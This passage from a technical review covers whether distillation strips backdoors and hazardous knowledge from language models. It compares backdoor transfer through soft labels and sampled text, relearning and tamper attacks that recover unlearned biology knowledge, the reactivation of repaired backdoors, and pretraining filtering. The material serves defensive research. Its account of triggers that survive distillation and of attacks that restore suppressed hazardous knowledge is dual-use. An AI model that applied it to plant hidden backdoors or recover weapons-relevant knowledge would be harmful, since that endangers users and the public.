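In one test, this score rated 0.984 at separating triggered from clean images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When a generator makes the images, the defence penalises the generator for producing suspicious ones. When the images are patches, the defence reduces the weight of suspicious ones in the loss, because discarding them could leave too little data.

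Not every random shuffle exposes the backdoor, so near the end of training the defence also searches for one small pattern that changes the student's outputs as much as possible when added to all the images. If the student has picked up a backdoor, this pattern may resemble its trigger. The student then learns to give the same outputs with and without the pattern.

The table compares students trained on real images with students trained on synthetic ones from a single method:

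| Backdoor | Real images | Synthetic images | Synthetic, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (grid) | 4.3% | 96.9% | 0.7% |
| Trojan (3 × 3 square) | 1.7% | 96.8% | 33.3% |
| Trojan (watermark) | 11.1% | 93.9% | 22.5% |
| Blend | 4.3% | 74.4% | 23.1% |
| Trojan (8 × 8 square) | 17.8% | 57.2% | 9.3% |
| Average of all ten | 5.5% | 48.3% | 10.3% |
| Average accuracy on clean images | 75.5% | 78.3% | 72.3% |

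The two parts of the defence partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. Against the watermark, attack success was 57 per cent with shuffling alone, 44 per cent with the later step alone, and 22.5 per cent with both. Against the grid, shuffling accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

The defence lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, and by 20 points for one student trained on patches. Real images gave lower attack success and higher accuracy than the defended synthetic ones, so they are the better choice for a developer who can get them. Without the defence, however, synthetic images produced slightly more accurate classifiers than 10,000 real images did, and a developer who measured only accuracy would have preferred them.

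### Benchmark knowledge and backdoors through four channels

Mansurov and colleagues compared a backdoor with a broader hidden property, knowledge of a benchmark. Benchmark knowledge matters commercially because a teacher trained on a test could inflate its student's score as well as its own. They distilled a Qwen teacher with 1.7 billion parameters into students with 1.7 and 0.6 billion, and a Gemma teacher with 4 billion into students with 4 and 2 billion.

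Each student learned from 3,000 examples, which were either number sequences or answers to ordinary questions from a collection called Dolly. For each kind of text, one student trained on the teacher's sampled text and another on its soft labels for the same text, so only the labels differed. The benchmarks were GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and ARC-Challenge, which has school-level ones. The table gives averages over the four students, and for the backdoor also over four triggers:

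| Distillation data | GPQA accuracy | ARC accuracy | Refusals with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 26.3% | 72.7% | 2.2% |
| Numbers, sampled text | 29.4% | 75.1% | 2.1% |
| Numbers, soft labels | 28.2% | 74.7% | 9.9% |
| Dolly, sampled text | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.3% |
| Dolly, soft labels | 31.1% | 75.2% | 31.0% |

Benchmark knowledge seems to have passed through all four channels, even though no benchmark question appeared in the data. The evidence is uneven. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on GPQA, so the original models knew almost nothing, and the test has only 198 questions. As a control, Mansurov and colleagues also distilled the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen from a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. With sampled numbers, this student scored only 1.5 points (three questions) lower on GPQA than the student of the benchmark-trained teacher.

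The ARC results are more convincing, since the test has more than a thousand questions. With sampled numbers, the same small Qwen scored 56.3 per cent after learning from the benchmark teacher and 47.4 per cent after learning from the clean one. Some of that gain may come from practice with the format, because the benchmark teacher had learned to answer with a single letter, just as the test required. The Gemma students barely changed on ARC, but the larger one had started at 89.4 per cent, slightly above its teacher. The evidence that benchmark knowledge passes through number sequences therefore comes mainly from Qwen models and ARC.

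Students trained on sampled text refused triggered prompts no more often than the original models did. With soft labels on Dolly, the refusal rate on triggered prompts reached 85.5 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, compared with 4 per cent on the same prompts without the trigger.

That highest figure is for a trigger designed to survive distillation. Both De Muri et al. and Lee, Kim et al. have shown that a backdoor can be made to survive if its condition occurs naturally in clean data. With the three rare triggers that Mansurov et al. tested, students trained on soft labels on Dolly refused 6.5 to 46 per cent of the time.

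Nearly all of these figures come from a single training run, and backdoor transfer can vary a lot between runs. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated their French backdoor experiment with three seeds, the students answered 15.0 to 38.8 per cent of triggered prompts in French. Differences of a few points between channels or triggers may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between sampled text and soft labels on Dolly is large and appears in both model families.

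The teachers' predictions on clean prompts suggest why soft labels transmit more of the backdoor than sampled answers do. Even without the trigger, the backdoored Qwen teacher gave the planted refusal an average log probability of −0.27 per token, and the Gemma teacher gave it −0.49. For a sentence of about twenty tokens, that is roughly a 1 in 200 chance for Qwen and 1 in 18,000 for Gemma. Three thousand sampled answers would therefore contain the sentence perhaps a dozen times for Qwen and probably not at all for Gemma, but soft labels can show a slightly raised probability for its opening words on every prompt.

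This can't be the whole explanation. Gemma's students inherited more of the backdoor than Qwen's, although their teacher's trace was fainter, and a trace on clean prompts doesn't identify the trigger word. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights may have learned the connection between the trigger and the backdoor behavior through something like subliminal learning.

Sampled text's good record of blocking backdoors may also depend on how little of it was used. Dubiński and colleagues also trained their student on sampled numbers, and it first answered a triggered prompt in French after about 3.4 million examples, more than a thousand times as many as Mansurov and colleagues used.

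### Why the results on rare triggers disagree

De Muri and colleagues found almost no transfer of rare triggers through soft labels, while Mansurov and colleagues found much more. Both used the trigger word "BadMagic". The trigger led De Muri and colleagues' student to comply with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests, and led Mansurov and colleagues' students to refuse between 11 and 41.5 per cent of ordinary requests. Both teams used a language model to judge answers and included students of the same size and family as the teacher, so these choices do not explain the gap.

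The strength of the teachers is an obvious difference between the two studies, but it probably explains only part of the gap in their results. De Muri and colleagues' BadMagic teacher complied with only 23 per cent of triggered requests, while Mansurov and colleagues' teachers refused at least 98.5 per cent. Even so, the Llama student would have complied with almost 10 per cent of requests if it had inherited the same share of its teacher's behaviour as the larger Gemma did. De Muri and colleagues' one strong teacher complied with 93 per cent of requests, and its student complied with 2 per cent.

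The planted behaviour probably matters more. The Llama student would have had to overcome its safety training to comply with a harmful request. But a chat model can already refuse requests, so it may take little to make it refuse when a prompt looks strange.

This makes it less clear what Mansurov and colleagues' students inherited. In 14 of 60 refusals by the larger Qwen students trained on soft labels, the stated reason was the trigger. For example, one response declined to write a database query containing "BadMagic" because this was supposedly not valid syntax. That looks more like a general tendency to reject odd strings than a link to one particular word. The original models rarely refused the same prompts, so distillation clearly changed their behavior, but Mansurov and colleagues did not test whether other odd strings also led to refusals.

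Sumit and colleagues did run such a test, and the results suggest the doubt is reasonable. They gave their models six other two-letter strings in place of the real trigger. The teachers refused between 13 and 99 per cent of prompts with the wrong string, depending on the model family and where the trigger had been in the prompt during training. A teacher at the upper end of that range has learned to refuse whenever something odd appears, which may be easier to pass on than a response to one exact string.

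Sumit and colleagues' low figures for clean data leave open whether backdoors survive distillation, because the team counted only refusals in the exact planted wording. By a similar measure, all of Mansurov and colleagues' students would have scored zero.

The amount of data also differed, at 52,000 prompts against 3,000. The effect of this difference is unclear, because more clean text gives the student more examples of normal behaviour but also gives faint signals in the soft labels more chances to add up. A fair comparison would require planting both behaviours equally strongly in the same model, distilling on the same data, and testing every student on the trigger and on other odd strings.

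### Student size

In every comparison that Mansurov and colleagues made with soft labels on Dolly, the smaller student inherited less of the backdoor:

| Student | Average of three rare triggers | Trigger designed to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion (same size as teacher) | 14.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 8.2% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion (same size as teacher) | 43.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 22.2% | 56.5% |

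With rare triggers, the smaller students refused about half as often as the same-size students. This may be due to their starting weights rather than their size. The same-size students started from the model that became the teacher, while the smaller ones started from different weights, which by itself would weaken any hidden transfer. Separating the two effects would require a same-size student that starts from unrelated weights.

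A small model still picked up benchmark knowledge. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen gained more on ARC from sampled Dolly answers than the larger Qwen did (7.3 points versus 4.3), probably because it had more room to improve.

Two smaller comparisons also gave mixed results. When Hong and colleagues replaced their 16-layer image teacher with a 40-layer one and kept the same student, the grid backdoor's success in the student fell from 96.9 to 4.6 per cent, even with synthetic images. In a comparison using one seed, Sumit and colleagues trained Llama students with 1 and 3 billion parameters on data that did contain the trigger. The trigger raised the larger student's refusal rate by 14 points and the smaller one's by 6, but neither refused the real trigger more often than the wrong strings. A developer can treat a small student as a mild advantage at most, and should choose its size for other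 reasons.

### Choices that lower the risk

The developer's most important choice is the source of the data. Real examples of the kind the teacher trained on are safer than synthetic or unrelated ones, and the developer needs to know who could have tampered with them. In one version of Sumit and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen student refused 7 per cent of triggered prompts when 60 of its 3,000 training prompts contained the trigger, and 95 per cent when 150 did.

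Poisoned data can give a student a backdoor even when the teacher is clean or there is no teacher. Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, on human-written answers plus 150 poisoned examples. With the same trigger placement, the Llama and Gemma students still refused 87 to 93 per cent of triggered prompts. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for images, where poisoned distillation data gave students of a clean teacher a strong backdoor.

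If the teacher is suspect and the data is clean, sampled text is safer than soft labels. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, the two passed on benchmark knowledge about equally well, although the usual objection to sampled text is that the student learns less from it. But sampling is not always safe. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that the teacher's probabilities can still pass on a backdoor in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores it.

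Starting the student from weights unrelated to the teacher's should also help, since it weakens most hidden transfer. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences can still pass between models that share neither starting weights nor architecture.

The training method also matters, and common precautions can strengthen the transfer of hidden preferences. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. A student with all its weights updated named cats 3 per cent of the time, while one with only a rank-1 LoRA trained, the smallest possible set of added weights, named them 87 per cent of the time. LoRA again passed on hidden preferences more strongly than full training when the data were filtered answers to ordinary instructions.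 Penalties that keep the student close to its starting weights, which one might expect to limit side effects, also strengthened the transfer.

Updating all the weights is not always safer. Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights of their student models, which still inherited backdoors through soft labels. When the trigger was present in the data, Sumit and colleagues' smaller Llama student picked up much less of the backdoor with LoRA than with full training, though again with one seed. Full training seems to help against signals hidden in harmless text, and LoRA may help against poisoned examples, so the better choice depends on whether the developer has more reason to distrust the teacher or the data.

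Feng and colleagues also found that hidden preferences transferred more strongly as the number of distinct examples grew, while repeating a small set did not have the same effect. This agrees with Prasanna and colleagues' advice to train for more passes over fewer examples. That advice is hard to follow for a developer who wants a capable student, because general ability usually benefits from more varied data, and a student with fresh weights needs a lot of it.

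## Testing whether the capability is gone

None of these precautions is certain to work, so a developer has to test the student before releasing it. One reasonable order is:

1. Decide in advance which scores would count as a failure.
2. Ask direct questions about the removed subject, neighbouring subjects and unrelated ones.
3. Fine-tune the student on the removed material at many learning rates, and do the same to a model that never had the capability.
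4. Fine-tune the student on some of the removed facts and test it on the others.
5. Try other attacks, including prompts, harmless training data and lower numerical precision.
6. If the worry is a backdoor, train the student on a few triggered examples and compare it with a clean model given the same training.
7. Read a sample of the answers before trusting an automatic score.

### Why direct questions prove little

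Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's weights or internal states. Some of their results on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25 per cent, were:

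| Model | Direct questions | Best prompt attack | Best attack on the model itself | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Someone who tested the rerouted model only with prompts would have concluded that the biology knowledge was gone, but most of it was still in the weights. Trying more prompts would not have settled the question. Che and colleagues point out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so a failed search leaves nearly all of them untried.

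A low score can also come from a broken model. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation. If a relearning attack raises such a model's score on the removed subject, the model may only have regained the ability to answer questions. The tester should therefore measure general ability before and after the attack.

The questions on neighbouring subjects show whether the removal also took away harmless knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, report that RMU multiplied a Llama model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) by about 10,000 on hazardous text and by about 100 on harmless text from the same fields. Perplexity on general Wikipedia text did not change, so a check on Wikipedia alone would have missed the damage. A student distilled from such a teacher would probably inherit the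 damage.

### Designing a relearning attack

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the forget set for 500 steps and measured it every five. They repeated this at ten learning rates, from one in a million to one in a thousand, because a rate that is too low hardly changes the model and one that is too high damages it. At each checkpoint they kept the score from whichever rate had worked best:

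$$A(t) = \max_{\eta}\; \text{accuracy}_{\eta}(t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the number of steps. The resulting curve can combine several runs. It describes an attacker who knows the best learning rate for any given budget.

Many published tests are much weaker. *BLADE* (2026) describes an attack with one pass through the forget set, one learning rate and one random seed. Even this attack hurt the paper's own method. If the attack had failed, that would have been little evidence that the capability was gone, since another learning rate might have worked.

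How much capability an attack recovers also depends on its training data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares attacks with different data, learning rates, optimisers and lengths. A mixture of forgotten and retained examples recovered the most, while paraphrases and other indirect substitutes recovered far less. But ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous capabilities in the test on cyber defence described earlier, so a tester should try both kinds of data.

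A developer who compares several methods also has to avoid choosing attacks that favor one of them. In the WMDP experiments, Lee and colleagues tested their own method against every attack they considered, and reported the most damaging attack for each method.

Relearning attacks take much less time than distillation. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, a relearning run with five checkpoints took 8 minutes, while distillation took about 7 hours. Testing ten learning rates would add less than an hour and a half.

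### Why the attack needs a baseline

An attack strong enough to expose a suppressed capability can also teach it to a model that never had it, which is why Lee and colleagues' arithmetic oracle reached about 50 per cent on multiplication and division. With numbers up to 20, there are only 400 possible multiplication problems, and the attack went through 7,500 short texts, so it could have taught the oracle many of the answers directly.

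A rule that failed any model scoring above 40 per cent after the attack would therefore have failed the oracle. Comparing the student with the oracle under the same attack is more useful. The attack on the oracle should also try all ten learning rates, because picking the best of ten noisy runs raises the score slightly by chance.

How quickly a model learns the capability is usually more informative than its final score, because after enough training every model may reach the same score, whatever it knew at the start. The tester can choose a target score, such as halfway between random guessing and the original model's score, and count the training steps each model needs to reach it.

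A student may also relearn the removed subject slowly because it is slow to learn anything. Rosati and colleagues showed that rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing what it knows. A useful control is to teach the student and the oracle an unrelated subject that neither has seen. If the student learns that subject more slowly than the oracle too, its slow relearning of the removed subject is weak evidence of removal.

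Most developers have no full-size oracle, but they can run the whole procedure at a small scale by training a small model on filtered data and comparing it with a small distilled student. This would show whether the method works in principle, though the capability might be harder to suppress in a larger teacher.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid much of the baseline problem by scoring the model on facts that the attack never teaches. Their test depends on a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $Y$ be the answer. An unlearning method $U$ has removed the fact from weights $\theta$ if

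$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it:

1. Collect facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
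2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 in their experiments).
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

If the model starts to answer the 157 questions correctly, it can't have learned the answers from the 628, so training must have undone a general tendency to hide facts of this kind. Deeb and Roger used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack, so a model that hid the facts in only one format would not pass. They also tried six learning rates and kept the best result.

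They report a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same attack}}$$

For facts that a Llama model had learned in pretraining, the attack's recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every unlearning method tested that kept general performance within 5 per cent of the original. The attack also recovered much of the forgotten material in one test of stronger unlearning, where RMU reduced accuracy on retained questions to 25 per cent.

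For invented birthdays that the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35 per cent for two other methods. Even these lower rates overstate the recovery, because the formula does not subtract lucky guesses. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same attack. If the original model scored close to 100 per cent, a recovery rate just above 30 per cent would mean that the attack recovered almost none of the birthdays.

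Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is stored more shallowly and is easier to remove. This is a reason to distrust tests that teach a model fictional facts and then remove them. Such tests include those on TOFU, a popular benchmark of invented biographies, which *BLADE* uses. A developer worried about hazardous knowledge from pretraining should test for facts that the teacher learned in pretraining.

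The attack could fail if a model hides each fact separately, since exposing 628 of them might not expose the rest. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays but still gave other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35 per cent, and the attack quickly raised it to 83 per cent. They warn that the attack might still miss facts hidden in entirely different parts of a network, so passing the test does not prove that the capability is gone.

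The test also works only for facts. Learning to write one program helps a model write another, so a skill such as coding can't be cleanly divided into a part to teach and a part to test. For skills, the tester has to compare the model with an oracle instead. Even for facts, Deeb and Roger had to remove questions from WMDP that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions.

Researchers still use the test, sometimes with much longer attacks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes up to 100 passes through the training facts, compared with Deeb and Roger's six. It averages accuracy over windows of ten passes and takes the highest average, which reduces the effect of a single lucky checkpoint. It also uses the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which can reveal partial knowledge that a count of correct answers would miss.

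### Which attacks predict the others

Nobody can try every attack, so it helps to know which ones are representative. Che and colleagues compared all eleven attacks on 65 versions of their Llama model, taken from different points in unlearning. Three underlying factors explained 89 per cent of the variation in how well the attacks worked, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit the same weaknesses.

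Fine-tuning on relevant biology gave the most cautious estimate of how much capability had been removed. The better of two fine-tuning attacks, one using LoRA and one updating all the weights, did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a prompt attack that most of the team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised scores by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

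Pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text were weaker attacks, but their success tended to correlate with that of the prompt attacks. They are therefore useful for predicting which of several models is most vulnerable to prompt attacks.

All 65 models came from one Llama model, and none was a student distilled into fresh weights. For such a student, I expect fine-tuning on the removed subject to overstate the risk that prompts could recover the capability, because fine-tuning may teach knowledge that no prompt could have brought out. Deeb and Roger's test is less prone to this problem.

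Ataee and Triantafillou cite work in which storing a model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, brought back supposedly unlearned knowledge. A developer who plans to publish a compressed version should test that version too, which takes almost no extra work.

### How quickly a removed backdoor returns

A low attack success rate can be as misleading as a low score on direct questions. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored image classifiers with five leading methods, then fine-tuned them for five passes over 1,000 images. Only a few of these images contained the trigger, fewer than 25 for a typical CIFAR-10 attack with 2,500 poisoned images.

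Further training quickly brought the backdoors back after every repair method. Attack success rose by an average of about 82 percentage points for a pruning method and 85 for a fine-tuning method, two of the best repair methods. Clean models given the same training did not acquire the backdoors, so the repaired models must have kept part of them.

Min and colleagues also repaired models by training them on images with the real trigger and correct labels. In one set of experiments, attack success was 1.3 per cent after this repair and rose to only 2.2 per cent after the extra training. A defender rarely has the real trigger, but the result shows that a lasting repair is possible. Min and colleagues' own method reconstructs an approximate trigger. With that method, attack success was 2.2 per cent after the repair and 4.6 per cent after the extra training.

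The clean model is as important here as the oracle is in a relearning attack. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that an attacker could easily restore the same backdoor after any of the defences tested, whereas a clean model needed seven passes through the data to learn a simple backdoor equally well. The settings differ, but seven passes is close enough to five that a clean model might also fail a somewhat longer test.

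Keeping the weights private does not fully prevent reactivation. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images. The changes imitated the effect of the extra fine-tuning and raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average, without altering the repaired models' weights. Changes designed for one repair method were less effective against the others, where attack success averaged 32 per cent.

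None of the five repair methods used distillation, so we don't yet know whether backdoors return as easily after attention distillation or in Pang and colleagues' partly randomised student. They should return less easily in a student with fresh weights, since it never held the teacher's backdoor weights, but it needs the same test.

### How scoring can hide a backdoor

Mansurov and colleagues first counted only word-for-word copies of the planted refusal, and every student in all four distillation channels scored 0.0 per cent. But a judge model classed up to 85.5 per cent of the same kind of responses as refusals.

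The students had learned to refuse without learning to recite the planted sentence. Some output statements that they couldn't help with the request, and others that they didn't understand it. The student with the highest rate came from a group that gave the planted sentence an average log probability of −0.58 per token on triggered prompts. Over about twenty tokens, the probability of producing the whole sentence is roughly 1 in 100,000, so exact matching had almost no chance of finding it.

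Looser matching did not solve the problem. Ignoring capitals and punctuation made no difference, and searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" missed real refusals and flagged ordinary answers as refusals.

A judge model needs checking as well. On the teachers, which did recite the sentence, the judge's results were within one percentage point of those from exact matching. Its judgments also matched those of human readers on 49 of 50 sampled responses. But a sample of 50 is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 89 per cent, so the judge is better for finding large effects than for measuring differences of a few points.

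Even a perfectly accurate judge can't establish why a student refuses. The trigger with the highest refusal rate scattered several common words through the prompt, which often made it ungrammatical. "I don't understand the question" is a fairly reasonable reply to such a prompt. A tester should therefore also try scattering other words, as Sumit and colleagues did with wrong triggers.

### From raw scores to a verdict

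Suppose a developer has suppressed hazardous biology in a teacher and distilled it into a student with fresh weights. The developer also has an oracle of the same size, and has decided to reject the student if more than a quarter of the removed knowledge might have survived. The figures here are invented:

| Model | Direct questions | Held-out facts after the attack | Steps to relearn biology | Steps to learn an unrelated subject |
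|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 70% | 72% | – | – |
| Suppressed teacher | 27% | 66% | 10 | 200 |
| Student | 26% | 37% | 170 | 200 |
| Oracle | 26% | 31% | 200 | 200 |

The direct questions do not separate the last three models. On the held-out facts, the oracle's 31 per cent shows what guessing and practice with the format can achieve, so the developer measures recovery from there:

$$\frac{37-31}{72-31} = 0.15 \qquad\qquad \frac{66-31}{72-31} = 0.85$$

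About 15 per cent of the knowledge seems to have survived in the student, compared with 85 per cent in the suppressed teacher. Deeb and Roger's formula would have divided the student's score of 37 by the original model's 72, giving 51 per cent and making the student look much worse.

The developer then has to allow for chance. With 314 test questions, as in two runs of Deeb and Roger's test, the margin of error on the six-point difference between student and oracle is about 7.4 points. The student can't pass on this evidence, because the true difference could be zero or as large as 13.4 points, which is a third of the knowledge.

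Suppose the developer writes four times as many questions and gets the same percentages. The margin falls to 3.7 points, so between 6 and 24 per cent of the knowledge survived, and the student now narrowly passes. The relearning speeds are consistent with this result, since the student relearns biology slightly faster than the oracle but learns the unrelated subject at the same rate. Most of the knowledge is therefore absent, but a small part leaked through distillation.

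Before releasing the student, the developer should check which questions it got right. A leak of 15 per cent may be tolerable if it is spread over the whole subject, but it could also mean that the student knows nearly everything about one dangerous pathogen.

### What the tests do not cover

The backdoor test requires examples that contain the trigger, so it can't detect a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. A developer can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the teacher, repeat the full distillation with that copy, and test whether the backdoor survives. This checks the procedure, but a real attacker's backdoor may be better hidden or designed to survive distillation.

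The same difficulty applies to hidden traits. Developers can test for a preference or a habit of cheating only if they think to look for it, and they also have to create a situation that brings it out. There may be no reliable way to create such a situation for strategic deception.

The tests also measure only what is in the weights, but a user can add information by pasting a chapter of a virology textbook into the prompt or connecting the student to a search engine. A student that has lost the facts but kept its general reasoning may be able to use this information at once. The oracle may too, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. A developer can check how much protection is left by repeating the direct questions with relevant passages in the prompt. If the student then does nearly as well as the original teacher, removing the knowledge from its weights mainly protects against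 users who can't find the material themselves.

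## Choosing between distillation and filtering the pretraining data

The main alternative to distillation is to train a model on filtered data from the start, like the oracle model used as a baseline in these tests. A developer who can keep hazardous text out of the pretraining data can release the resulting model without distilling it, and there is no teacher to pass on unwanted capabilities. However, hazardous text is difficult to find among trillions of tokens.

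### How well filtering works

The strongest public evidence comes from a project at EleutherAI, a research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology. Their filter has three steps:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology to make a blocklist.
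2. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in. About 92 per cent of documents pass this way, at almost no cost.
3. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and decides.

Running the classifier took 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model. For most of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the third step and removed the 8.4 per cent of documents that the blocklist flagged.

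The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and they kept their general knowledge. They also resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal states on hazardous text.

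The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the compute required would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of getting good training data might, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien has since written that he worries the work was too optimistic, and he now considers filtering insufficient for models with public weights.

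Removing whole documents also wastes good text, because a harmless article may contain a few hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, an unfiltered model needed a 7,000th of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about a 30th to match the document-filtered model. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology but not noticeably worse in other subjects. Restoring their medical knowledge took up to 13 times as many tokens as restoring it after unlearning with RMU.

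Results from Anthropic are less impressive. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Measured from the 25 per cent that guessing would give, the filter removed a third of the knowledge:

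$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = 0.33$$

The model had little of this knowledge to begin with, and the team did not test fine-tuning attacks. Other scores did not drop significantly, but performance on ordinary chemistry and biology dropped first when the filter removed too much data.

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has since explained why the company did not adopt filtering as its main defence. Wei said, without giving figures, that removing only very specific weapons information had relatively small effects, and that making a model truly unhelpful would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The disagreement with O'Brien and colleagues may be mostly about the goal. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to fail a set of factual questions, whereas Anthropic wanted much more capable models to be no help to someone building a weapon, even with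 search tools.

### Imperfect labels

A filter can discard harmless text and miss hazardous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged for removal were hazardous.

Missed text is the more serious problem. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter threshold, which removed nearly all the medical text but also much harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from what is left, but a model of any given size learns them less well.

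It is unclear whether a filter's mistakes matter more or less as models grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on deliberately poisoned data, which found that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If that also holds for hazardous text, a filter with a fixed error rate would become less safe as datasets grow. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that it could reverse if much larger models learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

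### Confining a capability to removable weights

Another approach is to try to control where the model stores what it learns from the hazardous text that still gets into the training data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set aside part of a network for the unwanted capability, trained the network so that hazardous text mainly changed that part, and then deleted that part.

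In the version that *Beyond Data Filtering* uses, each training step multiplies the gradient by a mask $m(x)$ that depends on the label of text $x$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

The mask has a 1 for each weight that the text may change and a 0 for each weight that it may not.

| Label | Shared weights | Removable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | In use, but fixed | Change |
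| Harmless | Change | Switched off |
| Uncertain | Change | Change |

Filtering may be simpler for a developer who has labels, but routing has the advantage of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the removable weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes them too. This is probably because they already predict such text fairly well, which leaves less for the shared weights to learn. For example, Cloud and colleagues routed everything a model learned about predicting the word "California" into a single number in its internal state. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words.

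*Beyond Data Filtering* measured the leakage from unlabelled data in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. A fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After deletion, the model still knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

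The advantage was smaller on real text. The same method removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and the table shows how long an attacker needed to restore it:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to restore biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Removable weights | 350 |

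Removable weights matched the strict filter while preserving more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. However, they slowed general learning by about 5 per cent, and some of their lead over the weaker filter may come from the model being slightly worse overall.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a more serious drawback. Strict masking made a model worse than an ordinary one even before any deletion, apparently because some neurons need to be trained on all the text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this masking with a newer method called GRAM. It added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language). In the main experiment, training on text about one of these subjects always updated that subject's module but updated the shared weights only half the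 time.

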